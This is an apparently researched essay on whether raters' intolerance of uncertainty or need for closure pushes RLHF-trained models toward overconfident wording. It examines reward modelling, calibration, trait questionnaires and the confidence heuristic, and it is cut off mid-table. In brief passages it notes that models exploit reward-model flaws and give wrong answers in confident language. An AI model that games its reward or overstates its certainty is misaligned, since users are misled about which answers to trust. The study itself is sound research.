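# Do Raters Who Dislike Uncertainty Train Models to Sound Overconfident?

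## How could a rater's dislike of uncertainty reach a model?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge from learning to predict the next word across enormous amounts of text. Developers then train them further to act as assistants that answer questions. In one round of this training, people called raters read two answers to the same prompt and record which is better, and the developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones raters preferred.

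Some raters dislike uncertainty more than others. Psychologists have two main names for this dislike. Intolerance of uncertainty is a disposition to find uncertain situations distressing and to react badly to them. Need for closure is a motive to reach a definite answer and keep it, rather than remain in ambiguity. Questionnaires measure both. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from more than 2,000 people, includes a need-for-closure scale on which people rate their agreement with items such as "I dislike unpredictable situations".

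If raters with these traits prefer answers that sound sure, training could pass their preference on to the model. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reported that AI tools may be inventing fewer facts but still deliver wrong answers in "polished, hyper-confident language". Such wording can have several causes, and whether raters are one of them depends on how the model is trained.

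### From two answers to a trained model

Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the method in three steps: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect people's preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is an old example, but OpenAI published how it trained the model, which few developers do now.

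*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. The researchers broke each ranking into pairs, so four answers gave six comparisons and nine gave 36. Each comparison yields a preference label, a record of which of two answers to the same prompt a rater judged better. Because of cost, most comparisons had only one rater, so nobody else could outvote a rater with unusual tastes.

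Some developers also ask raters how much better the winning answer is, on a scale of up to eight points. Lambert notes that developers usually reduce this to a winner and a loser before training. The training data then looks the same whether a rater very slightly disliked the losing answer because it began with "I think" or found it useless.

The labels go into a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The link between those numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

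$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose a plain answer has a reward of 1.5 and the same answer with "I think" in front has a reward of 1.0. The difference is 0.5, and the formula gives a 62% chance that a rater prefers the plain version. Equal rewards would give 50%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding ten to both rewards doesn't change it.

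In training, developers use the formula in reverse. They start with the raters' choices and look for rewards that would make those choices likely, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences. If raters chose the plain version over the hedged one in 60 of 100 such pairs, the best-fitting gap in reward would be the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. That gap is a hedging penalty. A hedge is wording that signals doubt about a claim, and the penalty is how much it lowers an answer's reward (or its chance of being preferred) when the content is otherwise equal.

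The procedure doesn't separate good reasons for a choice from bad ones. In a lecture that accompanies the book, Lambert says the single number has to reflect "the annotator's psychology" as well as helpfulness, honesty, tone and length.

In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards the kind of answer that scores well. A further term penalises drift from the language model's starting point, because without this restraint the language model tends to exploit flaws in the reward model. Other methods skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes in its survey of the field, adjusts the language model directly from the pairs of answers that raters compared. The term "preference-based training" covers both approaches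 here, since a bias in the raters' labels can affect the language model through either.

Preference training is only one part of how developers now finish a model. Lambert places it between instruction tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. He describes preference training as largely a matter of style. Opening an answer with "perhaps" is a stylistic choice, so preference training is a natural place to look for the origin of a confident tone. However, AI systems now produce many of the preference labels, and Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. An AI judge may have picked up human tastes from its own training, in which case a human rater's dislike of hedging could still reach the model indirectly.

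### What counts as overconfidence

People use the word "confidence" for three different properties of a model. The first is the set of probabilities it assigns internally to possible next words, which chatbot users normally don't see. The second is the percentage it gives when a user asks how sure it is. The third is the wording of its answer. "I'm sure it's Nouakchott" contains a strengthener, which is wording that signals certainty. "I think it's Nouakchott" contains a hedge. "It's Nouakchott" is a plain statement, with neither, but *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that readers tend to take plain statements as confident. A model can also decline to answer for lack of knowledge, which is what "refusal" means here.

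A model's internal probabilities, stated percentages and wording can express different levels of confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguish the overconfidence that preference-trained models put into words from the sharpened output probabilities that earlier researchers had reported in such models. A model's probabilities might be spread over several candidate answers while its text states one of them without hedging. Raters see only the text, so any direct effect of their temperament is on the wording and stated percentages, and any effect on the internal probabilities is a by-product of training.

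Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. For example, a model might answer 100 questions, stating 90% confidence on 40 of them and 60% on the other 60. If it gets 36 right in each group, it is well calibrated, because 36 is 90% of 40 and 60% of 60. If it gave the same answers but stated 90% confidence on all of them, it would still get 72 right but would be overconfident by 18 percentage points. Users could no longer use its stated confidence to tell the 40 fairly safe answers from the 60 that need checking.

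Hedging every answer would not fix this. If the model stated 60% confidence on the 40 questions it gets right 90% of the time, it would be underconfident by 30 points, and the user would waste time checking those answers. For example, when InstructGPT was asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved, including the material of the pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues counted the reply as a mistake, since the pumpkin would very likely explode. A rater would be right to mark it down, regardless of their score on a need-for-closure scale.

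So a hedging penalty is not in itself a defect. *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of biases in reward models, sets out the order that an unbiased reward model should produce: a plain correct answer at the top, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, with a plain wrong answer last. The sizes of the gaps matter as much as the order. Let G be what a plain statement gains over a hedged one when the answer is correct, and L what it loses when the answer is wrong. For a question on which the model has a probability *p* of being right, plain wording earns more on average when

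$$p > \frac{L}{G + L}$$

With equal gaps the threshold is 50%. If plain wording loses three times as much on a wrong answer as it gains on a right one, the threshold rises to 75%, and the model has reason to hedge whenever it is less sure than that. But if raters also mark down hedges on wrong answers, a plain error scores no worse than a hedged one. L is then zero or negative, and plain wording scores better on average however unsure the model is. A rater can produce this harmful case without any bad intent. Someone who does not know whether an answer is right, and who dislikes "I think" equally each time, will penalise hedges on correct and wrong answers alike.

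*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, observes that people may prefer a cautious answer where safety is at stake and dislike it in casual conversation. Its entry for "confidence bias" in preference data describes a narrower case, in which a rater prefers a fluent answer that is wrong. Detecting this bias requires checking the facts as well as counting hedges.

### The chain from trait to wording

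The hypothesis that dislike of uncertainty among raters makes models overconfident has four links:

1. The trait changes how a person judges hedged answers. Someone high in intolerance of uncertainty or need for closure marks down "I think it's X", relative to "It's X", more than other raters do.
2. The judgement enters the labels. The rater acts on the reaction when choosing between real answers, which also differ in length, accuracy and much else, and does so despite any written instructions.
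3. The reward model learns it, and gives hedged answers lower scores on prompts that no rater has seen.
4. Optimisation turns the lower scores into overconfident wording, because dropping a hedge is an easy way for the model to raise its reward.

A rater's dislike of uncertainty won't reach the model if any step between them fails. For example, firm instructions could override the rater's taste, or hedges could be too rare in the compared answers for the reward model to learn a pattern.

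InstructGPT offers a hint about every link after the first, although its raters may have favored hedging rather than disliked it. OpenAI had told them to reward "epistemic humility", a readiness to admit the limits of what one knows. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the raters therefore tended to reward hedging, that the reward model learned to do the same, and that this led to the pumpkin answer and others like it. If they are right, raters' attitude to hedging can affect how a model writes. But they did not test this, and the attitude came from the raters' instructions, so the example gives no reason to think that personality would have as strong an effect.

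*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) is the closest published account of the whole path from rater to model. It proposes that stress during labelling shifts what raters prefer, and traces how that shift could pass through the reward model into the finished system. The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no results. Stress is also temporary, whereas intolerance of uncertainty and need for closure are lasting dispositions, but the paper's reasoning about averages applies to both. Independent differences between raters average out as labels accumulate if they scatter evenly around a common preference, but a bias that most raters share remains.

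Finding that a model is overconfident would not confirm that raters made it so, because models can become overconfident without raters. *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, an MIT EECS article on research at the university, describes one way this happens. Reinforcement learning for reasoning commonly rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, with nothing in between, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as a careful derivation and the model has no incentive to report doubt.

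Many writers nevertheless treat the raters' part as settled. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) asserts that raters "penalize responses that admit uncertainty or say 'I don't know'" and builds an account of confident fabrication on that claim, but describes the paper as conceptual and analysed no dataset. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) likewise states that raters often prefer confident-sounding answers regardless of correctness, citing Zhou and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues do have data, but their finding is narrower. The labels they examined tended to disfavour hedges but showed no preference for strengtheners.

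Even a solid demonstration that raters penalise hedging would leave the question about temperament open. Write a rater's hedging penalty as

$$\text{penalty} = a + s \times z$$

where *z* is the rater's score on a trait such as need for closure, counted in standard deviations from the mean. The average penalty is *a*. The trait slope is *s*, the change in the penalty for each standard deviation of the trait.

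Suppose *a* is 0.4 and *s* is zero. Every kind of rater then penalises hedges equally, perhaps because hedged answers seem less helpful or because raters have noticed that they are more often wrong. Training would push the model away from hedging, and replacing anxious raters with relaxed ones would change nothing. Now suppose *a* is zero and *s* is 0.2. Raters high in the trait would penalise hedges and raters low in it would favour them, so their effects would roughly cancel in a pool with the usual mix. The raters' traits would affect individual labels a good deal but would hardly affect the model, unless the developers happened to recruit from one end of the scale.

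The popular view concerns *a*. If raters who dislike uncertainty are to blame, *s* must also be positive. Showing that requires different evidence, namely trait scores and judgements of hedged answers from the same people.

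## What do scales of intolerance of uncertainty and need for closure measure?

A rater's trait score normally comes from a questionnaire. Clinical psychologists wrote the intolerance of uncertainty questionnaires to explain why some people worry so much, and social psychologists wrote the need for closure questionnaires to explain how people settle on beliefs. Neither group had data labelling in mind, so the statements in these questionnaires need a close look.

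### Intolerance of uncertainty began with worry

Freeston and colleagues published the first scale of intolerance of uncertainty in 1994. Its 27 statements describe reactions to uncertainty and draw on clinical observation of people with generalised anxiety disorder, whose main symptom is persistent worry. In the English version, *IUS* (Buhr and Dugas, 2002), people rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"), so totals can range from 27 to 135. Some statements describe distress ("Uncertainty makes me uneasy, anxious, or stressed"). Others describe an inability to act ("When it's time to act, uncertainty paralyses me") or a sense of injustice ("It's unfair not having any guarantees in life").

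In *The Intolerance of Uncertainty Scale* (2002), Buhr and Dugas reported that the English version had excellent internal consistency, meaning that people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others. Scores were also fairly stable over five weeks. But some statements are nearly duplicates, and a few, such as "My mind can't be relaxed if I don't know what will happen tomorrow", are so close to the symptoms of generalised anxiety that the scale may measure worry itself.

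Carleton and colleagues (2007), in *Fearing the unknown*, used two samples of undergraduates to cut the scale to 12 items. The short form correlates very highly with the long one and has largely replaced it. One part has prospective items, about wanting to know what is coming and preparing for it, and the other has inhibitory items, about freezing or backing away when unsure. Carleton and colleagues also defined the trait more narrowly than Freeston and colleagues had, as a tendency to find the possibility of a bad event unacceptable, however unlikely the event is. On that definition, people high in the trait dislike a possible harm more than a gap in their knowledge.

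The long scale also has several statements about what uncertain people are like, such as "Being uncertain means that a person is disorganized". A rater who agrees with these might think less of a model that hedges by writing "I think". The simplified 12-item version that Bottesi, Noventa and colleagues (2019) tested on Italian adults in *Seeking certainty about Intolerance of Uncertainty* has no such statements. Its items are about the respondent's own reactions and the value of being prepared.

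Among the 758 adults whose answers Bottesi and colleagues analysed, the total score had a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of .87. Alpha runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the number of items and with how strongly they correlate. The average total was 26.7 on a scale from 12 to 60, with a standard deviation of 8.2. Someone one standard deviation above average therefore scores about 35, or 2.9 per item, slightly below the middle of the five-point scale. The sample left out people with current psychological disorders, but many pools of raters would too, more or less. A rater who counts as high in the trait may therefore find the statements only somewhat true of themselves.

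Scores didn't differ by sex or education in this sample, and they fell only slightly with age (a correlation of −.14). If that holds elsewhere, a developer couldn't guess a pool's intolerance of uncertainty from its raters' sex or education. The trait is fairly stable but not fixed. When 156 psychology students took the questionnaire twice, a month apart, their scores correlated at .74. A student who scored one standard deviation above average the first time would be expected to score about three-quarters of a standard deviation above average the second time.

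It is less clear what the scale measures besides uncertainty. Total scores in the Italian sample correlated at .53 with worry, at .56 with a separate measure of tolerance for uncertainty, and at .63 with "negative problem orientation", a habit of seeing problems as threatening and beyond one's ability to solve. When the researchers held the other measures constant, the link with worry almost disappeared (.09), but the link with negative problem orientation remained (.47). So a high score may partly reflect low confidence in one's ability to cope. In *From Uncertainty to Anxiety*, a review of the field, Gu, Gu and colleagues (2020) accept the scale's statistical record but write that researchers don't know exactly what it measures.

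### One trait or two?

Researchers have found from one to five groups of items in the 27-item scale, depending on the language and the sample. For the 12-item form, they disagree only about whether the prospective and inhibitory items measure two traits or one.

Bottesi and colleagues approached this with a bifactor model. It treats each person's answer to an item as a sum of three things:

$$\text{answer} = g \times \text{general} + h \times \text{group} + \text{error}$$

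"General" is a tendency that affects all 12 items. "Group" is an additional tendency that affects only the prospective items or only the inhibitory ones. The weights *g* and *h*, called loadings, differ from item to item, and squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in answers that the factor explains. "When I'm not sure what to do I freeze" had a loading of .59 on the general factor and .67 on the inhibitory factor, so these explained about 35% and 44% of the variation, and the item depends heavily on something specific to freezing. For "It bothers me when there are things I don't know", the general factor explained 46% and the prospective factor only 3%.

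The general factor accounted for 87% of the reliable variation in total scores. Bottesi and colleagues cite three earlier studies of the 12-item scale that put the figure between 75% and 86%. After they removed the general factor, the reliability of what remained was .35 for the inhibitory part and only .07 for the prospective part, which means the latter was nearly all noise. The subscales' summed scores are more reliable (.86 and .78), but most of that reliability comes from the general factor, which both subscales share.

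The bifactor model also fitted the data better than a model with one factor or two correlated factors. Bottesi and colleagues rightly don't rely on this result. Bifactor models are flexible enough to fit odd patterns of answers, so they tend to fit better whether or not they describe the mind correctly. The breakdown of the total score is better evidence. Freeston, who had led the work on the original scale, was one of the researchers who reached this conclusion about the prospective part.

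Some evidence still supports dividing the trait into separate parts. In *Intolerance of uncertainty* (2008), Berenbaum and colleagues found that its subscales had different patterns of association with need for closure, personality and psychopathology. When Bottesi and colleagues let their two group factors correlate, the correlation was −.66. This means that, once the general dislike of uncertainty is removed, people who score higher on the prospective items tend to score lower on the inhibitory ones. This makes sense, because gathering information and freezing up are opposite ways of coping.

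A study of raters should therefore use the total score. However, this score does not distinguish raters who respond to doubt by looking for more information from those who respond by wanting the doubt to stop, and the two groups might react quite differently to a caveat.

### Need for closure began with how people form beliefs

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski was interested in when people stop thinking about a question. In his theory, the need for closure works in two stages. Before people have an answer, it makes them "seize" on the first evidence that supplies one. Once they have an answer, it makes them "freeze" on it and resist anything that would reopen the question. Any firm answer can satisfy the need.

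Kruglanski first treated need for closure as a passing state. In 1994 he and Donna Webster proposed that people also have lasting differences in it, and published a 42-item scale to measure these differences. The items fall into five facets. The table gives a statement for each, taken from descriptions of the scale in *Toward a Structurally-Sound Model of Uncertainty-Related Personality Traits* (Rautu, 2018), a doctoral thesis that compares several such questionnaires, and *Motivation to comply with task rules and multitasking performance* (Szumowska, Kossowska and Roets, 2018). The last column gives each facet's reliability in a later 15-item version, which Staszak, Maciejowska and colleagues gave to 380 Polish adults for *The Relationship between the Need for Closure and Coronavirus Fear* (2022).

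| Facet | Sample statement | Alpha in the 15-item version (Staszak and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Order | "I think that having clear rules and order at work is essential for success" | .78 |
| Predictability | "I don't like to be with people who are capable of unexpected actions" | .76 |
| Discomfort with ambiguity | "I don't like situations that are uncertain" | .56 |
| Closed-mindedness | "I do not usually consult many different opinions before forming my own view" | .59 |
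| Decisiveness (revised) | "I would rather make a decision quickly than sleep over it" | .75 |

Webster and Kruglanski reported that a single underlying factor, with allowances for the facets, fitted their data best. Neuberg, Judice and West disagreed in 1997, arguing that the items had too little in common and that the analysis pointed to several factors, according to *Factor Structure and Internal Consistency* (Jaume, Schetsche and colleagues, 2022). They also objected that the scale overlapped heavily with an existing one for personal need for structure. Kruglanski and colleagues replied the same year that the overlap was to be expected, since the two scales grew out of the same idea, and that a total score can be useful for testing predictions even if the items don't form a single dimension.

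That reply is partly right, because a total score made of loosely related parts can still predict behaviour. But if the total did predict a hedging penalty, nobody could tell which part was responsible. If it didn't, one facet that does predict the penalty might be masked by four that don't.

Decisiveness was the weakest facet of Webster and Kruglanski's need for closure scale. One item, "I usually make important decisions quickly and confidently", describes an ability to reach closure more than a need for it, and a person can want a decision but be bad at making one. In 2007 Roets and Van Hiel replaced the facet with items about wanting to decide quickly. Some researchers leave out whole facets. Szumowska and colleagues, for example, scored only order, predictability and discomfort with ambiguity because, they argued, the decisiveness and closed-mindedness items also measure things other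 than motivation.

Pierro and Kruglanski went back to the theory to revise the scale again, writing a 14-item test that scores urgency (seizing) and permanence (freezing) separately. Its total score correlates at .92 with the original scale in American data. Jaume and colleagues found that urgency and permanence correlated at only .29 among 338 Argentinian students, so many people who want an answer quickly don't cling to it afterwards, and vice versa.

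Roets and Van Hiel's 15-item version of the Need for Closure Scale (2011) is the obvious choice for busy raters. Pehlivanova, Weiler and Greyson (2024), in *Cognitive styles and psi*, report that its developers found an alpha of .87 for the total score and a correlation of .79 between total scores a month apart. The total score is therefore about as reliable and stable as scores on the short intolerance-of-uncertainty scales.

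The short facets have only three items each, so some loss of reliability is inevitable, and Staszak and colleagues point out that alpha can understate the reliability of very brief scales. But brevity doesn't fully explain the ambiguity facet's alpha of .56, because the order facet also has three items and its alpha is .78. The ambiguity items have less in common, since these alphas imply an average correlation of about .30 between them, compared with about .54 between the order items.

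Low reliability makes a real trait slope look smaller. If raters' hedging penalty truly rises by 0.2 for each standard deviation of a trait, and the measure of that trait has reliability *R*, the slope that a study can expect to find is

$$s_{\text{observed}} = s_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R}$$

The expected slope is 0.19 with the 15-item total, which has a reliability of .87. It falls to 0.15 with the ambiguity facet alone, which has a reliability of .56, and the study needs many more raters to distinguish that slope from zero. This is unfortunate because discomfort with ambiguity is probably the facet that matters most for how raters respond to hedges.

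### Time pressure, noise and fatigue

Kruglanski continued to regard need for closure as a state. On his account, it rises when an answer becomes more valuable or further thought becomes more burdensome, for instance when time is short, information is hard to process, or the task is dull. It falls when a mistake would have serious consequences or when thinking is enjoyable. Rautu cites experiments from 1983 to 1993 in which Kruglanski, Webster and others varied time pressure, fatigue, background noise and the attractiveness of the task, and found effects in line with the theory.

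The questionnaire gives these experiments some support. When Webster and Kruglanski tested their new scale, people with high scores behaved in some of the same ways as people in the pressured conditions of earlier studies. That agreement is encouraging, but Webster and Kruglanski were testing their own theory. The experiments also date from a period when psychologists often used small samples and seldom registered their analyses in advance, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size.

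Noise and time pressure can also make people less able to think, not only less willing. If someone in a noisy room takes the first plausible answer, the choice doesn't show whether they had a stronger wish for closure or too little attention to spare. A study by Sankaran and colleagues, which Szumowska and colleagues describe, suggests that motivation plays a part in the lasting trait. People with a high need for closure put less effort into a task when its goal was unimportant, but not when it was important, which a lack of ability alone would not easily explain.

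Labelling work can combine several of the conditions in Kruglanski's list. A rater may have hundreds of similar comparisons to make, a target to meet and little interest in most of the prompts. If these conditions raise everyone's need for closure by the same amount, they could raise the average hedging penalty without changing the trait slope. Giving the same raters shorter shifts would then help more than choosing calmer people. A questionnaire filled in at recruitment would miss this effect because it records how people see themselves in general. It would also miss the effect of stress during labelling that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize.

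### How much do the traits overlap?

Else Frenkel-Brunswik described a third trait, intolerance of ambiguity, in 1949, decades before the other two had names. She had noticed that very prejudiced children tended to sort people into strict categories, such as strong and weak, and that they quickly formed an impression of an ambiguous picture and were slow to revise it. In 1962 Stanley Budner redefined intolerance of ambiguity as a tendency to see ambiguous situations as threatening, and tolerance as a tendency to see them as desirable. Later questionnaires include items on discomfort (such as being disturbed at not knowing how one's actions will affect other people), black-and-white moral views, and enjoyment of complex problems.

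The questionnaires for intolerance of uncertainty, intolerance of ambiguity and need for closure overlap, although the three concepts are easy to tell apart in principle. Gu and colleagues use "uncertainty" only for not knowing whether, when or how something will happen, and "ambiguity" for something present that can be read in more than one way, such as the drawing that can be either a vase or two faces. Need for closure is a motive to end the state of not knowing, whatever its source. But the item "I don't like situations that are uncertain", which belongs to the need-for-closure scale, would fit just as well in either of the others.

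In 1994, Webster and Kruglanski found that their need for closure scale correlated only moderately with an older measure of intolerance of ambiguity, which they took as a sign that they had measured something new. Pehlivanova and colleagues convert that correlation, and those with dogmatism and enjoyment of thinking, into effect sizes of 0.58 to 0.60, which correspond to correlations of about .28 in absolute value.

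Rautu's results suggest the opposite. He gave questionnaires on all three traits to 680 Americans, about half of them students and half workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks that researchers have also used to collect labels. He fitted a bifactor model to each questionnaire and correlated the general factors, which removes random error and anything specific to a single facet. The general factor for need for closure correlated with the one for intolerance of uncertainty at .89 to 1.00, and with the one for intolerance of ambiguity at .93 to 1.00, depending on how he grouped the items. With correlations this high, the questionnaires rank people almost identically on whatever their items have in common.

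The same analysis of 360 Italian students gave lower figures, from .63 to .85 for intolerance of uncertainty and need for closure. Rautu suspects that this is because the Italians completed each questionnaire separately, while the Americans saw all the items shuffled together. The Italians could therefore settle into a particular way of answering each questionnaire, which would make the questionnaires look more distinct than they are. This explanation is plausible, but shuffling doesn't remove a general habit of agreeing with statements, which could raise the American figures. Bottesi and colleagues write that earlier research had shown intolerance of uncertainty to be distinct from need for closure and other related traits. Both sides agree that the two traits are closely related, and the American figures make it hard to treat them as independent explanations of a rater's behaviour.

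A near-perfect correlation between general factors still leaves room for the facets to differ. Closed-mindedness, in particular, had only a weak connection to the general factor of need for closure. Rautu therefore also sorted all the individual items afresh, ignoring which questionnaire they came from, and found four groups that appeared in every sample:

- **Uncertainty distress** covers anxiety and paralysis when unsure. It correlated at .77 with a personality trait called withdrawal, which combines anxiety, low mood and self-consciousness.
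- **Preference for structure** covers planning, routine and gathering information in advance. It correlated at .66 with orderliness.
- **Preference for novelty and complexity** covers enjoyment of surprises and hard problems, and correlated at .88 with curiosity.
- **Categorical thinking** covers black-and-white judgements and impatience with the idea that a question may have more than one valid answer. It correlated at .73 with naive beliefs about knowledge, such as that truth is simple and authorities know best.

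The intolerance-of-uncertainty items about freezing fall mostly under distress. The need-for-closure items are spread across all four groups, so two raters may get the same total for different reasons, one for being tidy and the other for being dogmatic.

### Which trait fits the judging of a hedged answer?

Suppose a rater is comparing two answers to a question about the capital of Mauritania, "I think it's Nouakchott" and "It's Nouakchott". The rater won't be harmed if the answer is wrong. Most items on the intolerance-of-uncertainty scale barely apply here, because they concern surprises, plans and the future. The exception is "It bothers me when there are things I don't know". The need-for-closure scale is more relevant. Pehlivanova and colleagues quote an item from its 15-item version, "I dislike questions which could be answered in many different ways". Someone who agrees with that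 is saying they dislike something very like the hedged answer.

Intolerance of uncertainty would fit better than need for closure where the doubt concerns a possible harm. "This mole is probably harmless" leaves a chance that it isn't, which people high in the trait find hard to accept even when the chance is remote. But that describes a worried user more than a paid rater, who is usually judging an answer to somebody else's question. Need for closure therefore fits most labelling better, while intolerance of uncertainty matters more for medical, legal or financial prompts, or when a chatbot's own users supply the labels.

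Even for need for closure, the prediction depends on what the rater already knows. A rater who doesn't know the answer is still seizing, and can seize on a plain statement more easily than a hedged one. A rater who is sure of the answer has already frozen, so they will mainly care whether the model agrees with them, and might even welcome a hedge on an answer that contradicts theirs. If so, urgency should predict that raters penalize hedging on unfamiliar questions, and permanence should predict hostility to unwelcome answers, hedged or not. The two tendencies correlate at only .29 in Jaume and colleagues' data, so a single total score would hide the difference between them.

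The traits could also make raters favour hedges. Bottesi and colleagues list excessive information seeking, avoidance and impulsive decisions as typical reactions of people who can't tolerate uncertainty. Someone who wants every relevant fact would find "this depends on your other medication" useful. Preference for structure, which Rautu found in many of the need-for-closure items about order, correlated at .70 with a habit of weighing the evidence before deciding and at −.36 with deciding on the spur of the moment. Careful planners may therefore score high on need for closure and still welcome a caveat. This reasoning rests on the wording of the items and can't replace data on whether people with a high need for closure want caveats removed.

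### Do the scores predict what people do?

People's self-descriptions are useful here only if they are related to how those people choose between answers. Rautu reviews many studies in which people with a high need for closure searched for less information, considered fewer hypotheses and relied more on early clues. However, he found no such relationship in his own test of evidence gathering.

He gave participants three online tasks based on a standard experiment in which people choose between given hypotheses and can click for more evidence before deciding. Neither trait predicted how much evidence they requested. The number of requests had a correlation of .00 with need for closure and .05 with intolerance of uncertainty. If need for closure makes people seize on an early answer, high scorers should have requested less. People with high scores on either scale decided somewhat faster (−.20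 and −.17) and were less engaged in the tasks overall, but neither trait significantly predicted whether they got the answer right.

Categorical thinking was a better predictor. It correlated at .35 with jumping to conclusions (the tendency to decide on extremely little evidence) and at −.39 with accuracy. Lack of effort explained part of this, since people high in categorical thinking were also much less engaged, but the link remained when Rautu controlled for engagement. A few items within the questionnaires may therefore predict how people treat evidence even though the totals don't.

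Rautu has doubts about his own tasks because the session took over two hours, many people dropped out, and clicking for more evidence of known value is simpler than deciding what to believe in ordinary life. Judging two finished answers differs from both, because the rater normally can't get more evidence except by looking things up. Still, the result counts against the assumption that people who score high on the questionnaire judge hastily.

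There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. Rune and Keech (2023), in *Is it time to stock up?*, surveyed 790 Australians about panic buying in April and May 2020 and expected people who were less tolerant of uncertainty to buy more. They report that people's attitudes to stocking up and the risk they saw in not doing so predicted purchases of all three kinds of goods. They don't list intolerance of uncertainty as a predictor for any of the three. Their statistical models also included closely related traits, such as sensitivity to anxiety, which may have hidden some of its effect, and people reported their own purchases. Even so, a sudden shortage of necessities in a pandemic is close to what the scale's items describe. If the trait had little effect on behavior in that situation, it may have less when raters compare two chatbot answers about geography.

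Pehlivanova and colleagues looked for studies relating need for closure to objective measures of how well people evaluate evidence, and found none. They then compared 144 people in four groups: academic and lay believers in psychic phenomena, and academic and lay sceptics. The groups had nearly the same average need for closure, between 3.0 and 3.2 on a six-point scale, though lay believers did score differently from the others on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking. The study was too small to detect weak effects, but here too the researchers could learn little from need-for-closure scores about how people had come to their views.

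The findings on following rules are more consistent. Szumowska and colleagues gave people two tasks side by side on a screen, spotting letters on the right and checking sums on the left. They told some participants to do both as well as possible and others to concentrate on one. In the first of their three studies, with 203 participants, they also told some people that the test measured an important ability and others that it was a trial run of filler material. People with a high need for closure followed their instructions more closely than others did, and performed accordingly, but only when they believed the test was important. In the second study, the effect held after the researchers controlled for working memory. In the third, it appeared only among people who had to do both tasks.

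The researchers' explanation is that people who dislike uncertainty are keen to follow a clear rule because it reduces uncertainty. They cite an experiment by Jaśko and colleagues in which a rule recommended either a long or a short search for information before a decision. People with a high need for closure searched for longer under the long rule and stopped sooner under the short one, while people with a low need hardly changed. The direction of the trait's effect depends on what the situation seems to require, which might help to explain why the trait predicts haste in some studies and nothing in others.

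Raters work under written instructions. If these findings carry over to labelling, the link between a rater's need for closure and their preference for confident answers could reverse depending on the guidelines. For example, OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to reward epistemic humility. The raters with the greatest need for closure may have been the most diligent in rewarding hedges, if they thought the work mattered.

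## Do people in general prefer confident answers?

In the formula for a rater's hedging penalty, *a* is the average penalty before accounting for temperament. Well before chatbots became common, psychologists ran experiments on how people react to doubt expressed by financial advisers, witnesses and sports forecasters. They found that the reaction depends on how the speaker words the doubt and on whether listeners later find out who was right.

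### The confidence heuristic

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers, each of whom gave the probability that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, while the other gave probabilities that were too extreme. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. An adviser's confidence also affected how much students thought the adviser knew and, in the third experiment, how often they thought the adviser had correctly predicted whether a stock would rise.

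Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic: people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. The assumption can be sensible. Suppose a chatbot's plain answers are right 80% of the time and its hedged answers 60% of the time. A rater sees one of each, and they contradict each other. If exactly one is right and the errors are otherwise independent, the chance that it is the plain one is

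$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 0.73$$

The fraction divides the chance that the plain answer is right and the hedged one wrong by the chance that exactly one of them is right. A rater who can't check the facts should therefore choose the plain answer, even if hedges don't bother them. But this reasoning gives no reason to prefer "It's Nouakchott" to "I think it's Nouakchott", since both are right or both are wrong. Counting how often plain answers beat hedged ones in ordinary labels therefore mixes a reasonable inference with the hedging penalty, which is measured by comparing answers with the same content.

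### An unsure adviser or uncertain advice?

In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants to separate advisors' doubt about their own judgement from uncertainty about the outcome. A forecaster who says "I'm not sure, but I think the Cubs will win" seems unsure of their own judgement, while one who gives the Cubs a 57% chance may be very sure of that figure.

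In most of the studies, participants predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games and earned more if they were right. Before each prediction, they read advice that the researchers had based on betting markets so that it was always good. The researchers varied the adviser's confidence separately from the certainty of the advice. Participants then rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed. The table combines wordings and results from two accounts of the paper, Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) and a blog post, *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice, but they do dislike advisors who are uncertain* (2022).

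| Wording of the advice | Rating |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but I think that …" | Lower than for advisers who sounded confident |
| "… will probably win the game" | Lower than for a flat prediction |
| "I am 57% confident that …" | Same as for a flat prediction |
| "… are more likely to win this game" | Same as for a flat prediction, or higher |
| "There is a 57% chance that …" | Higher than for a flat prediction |
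| "I am very confident that …" | Higher than for advisers who expressed less confidence |

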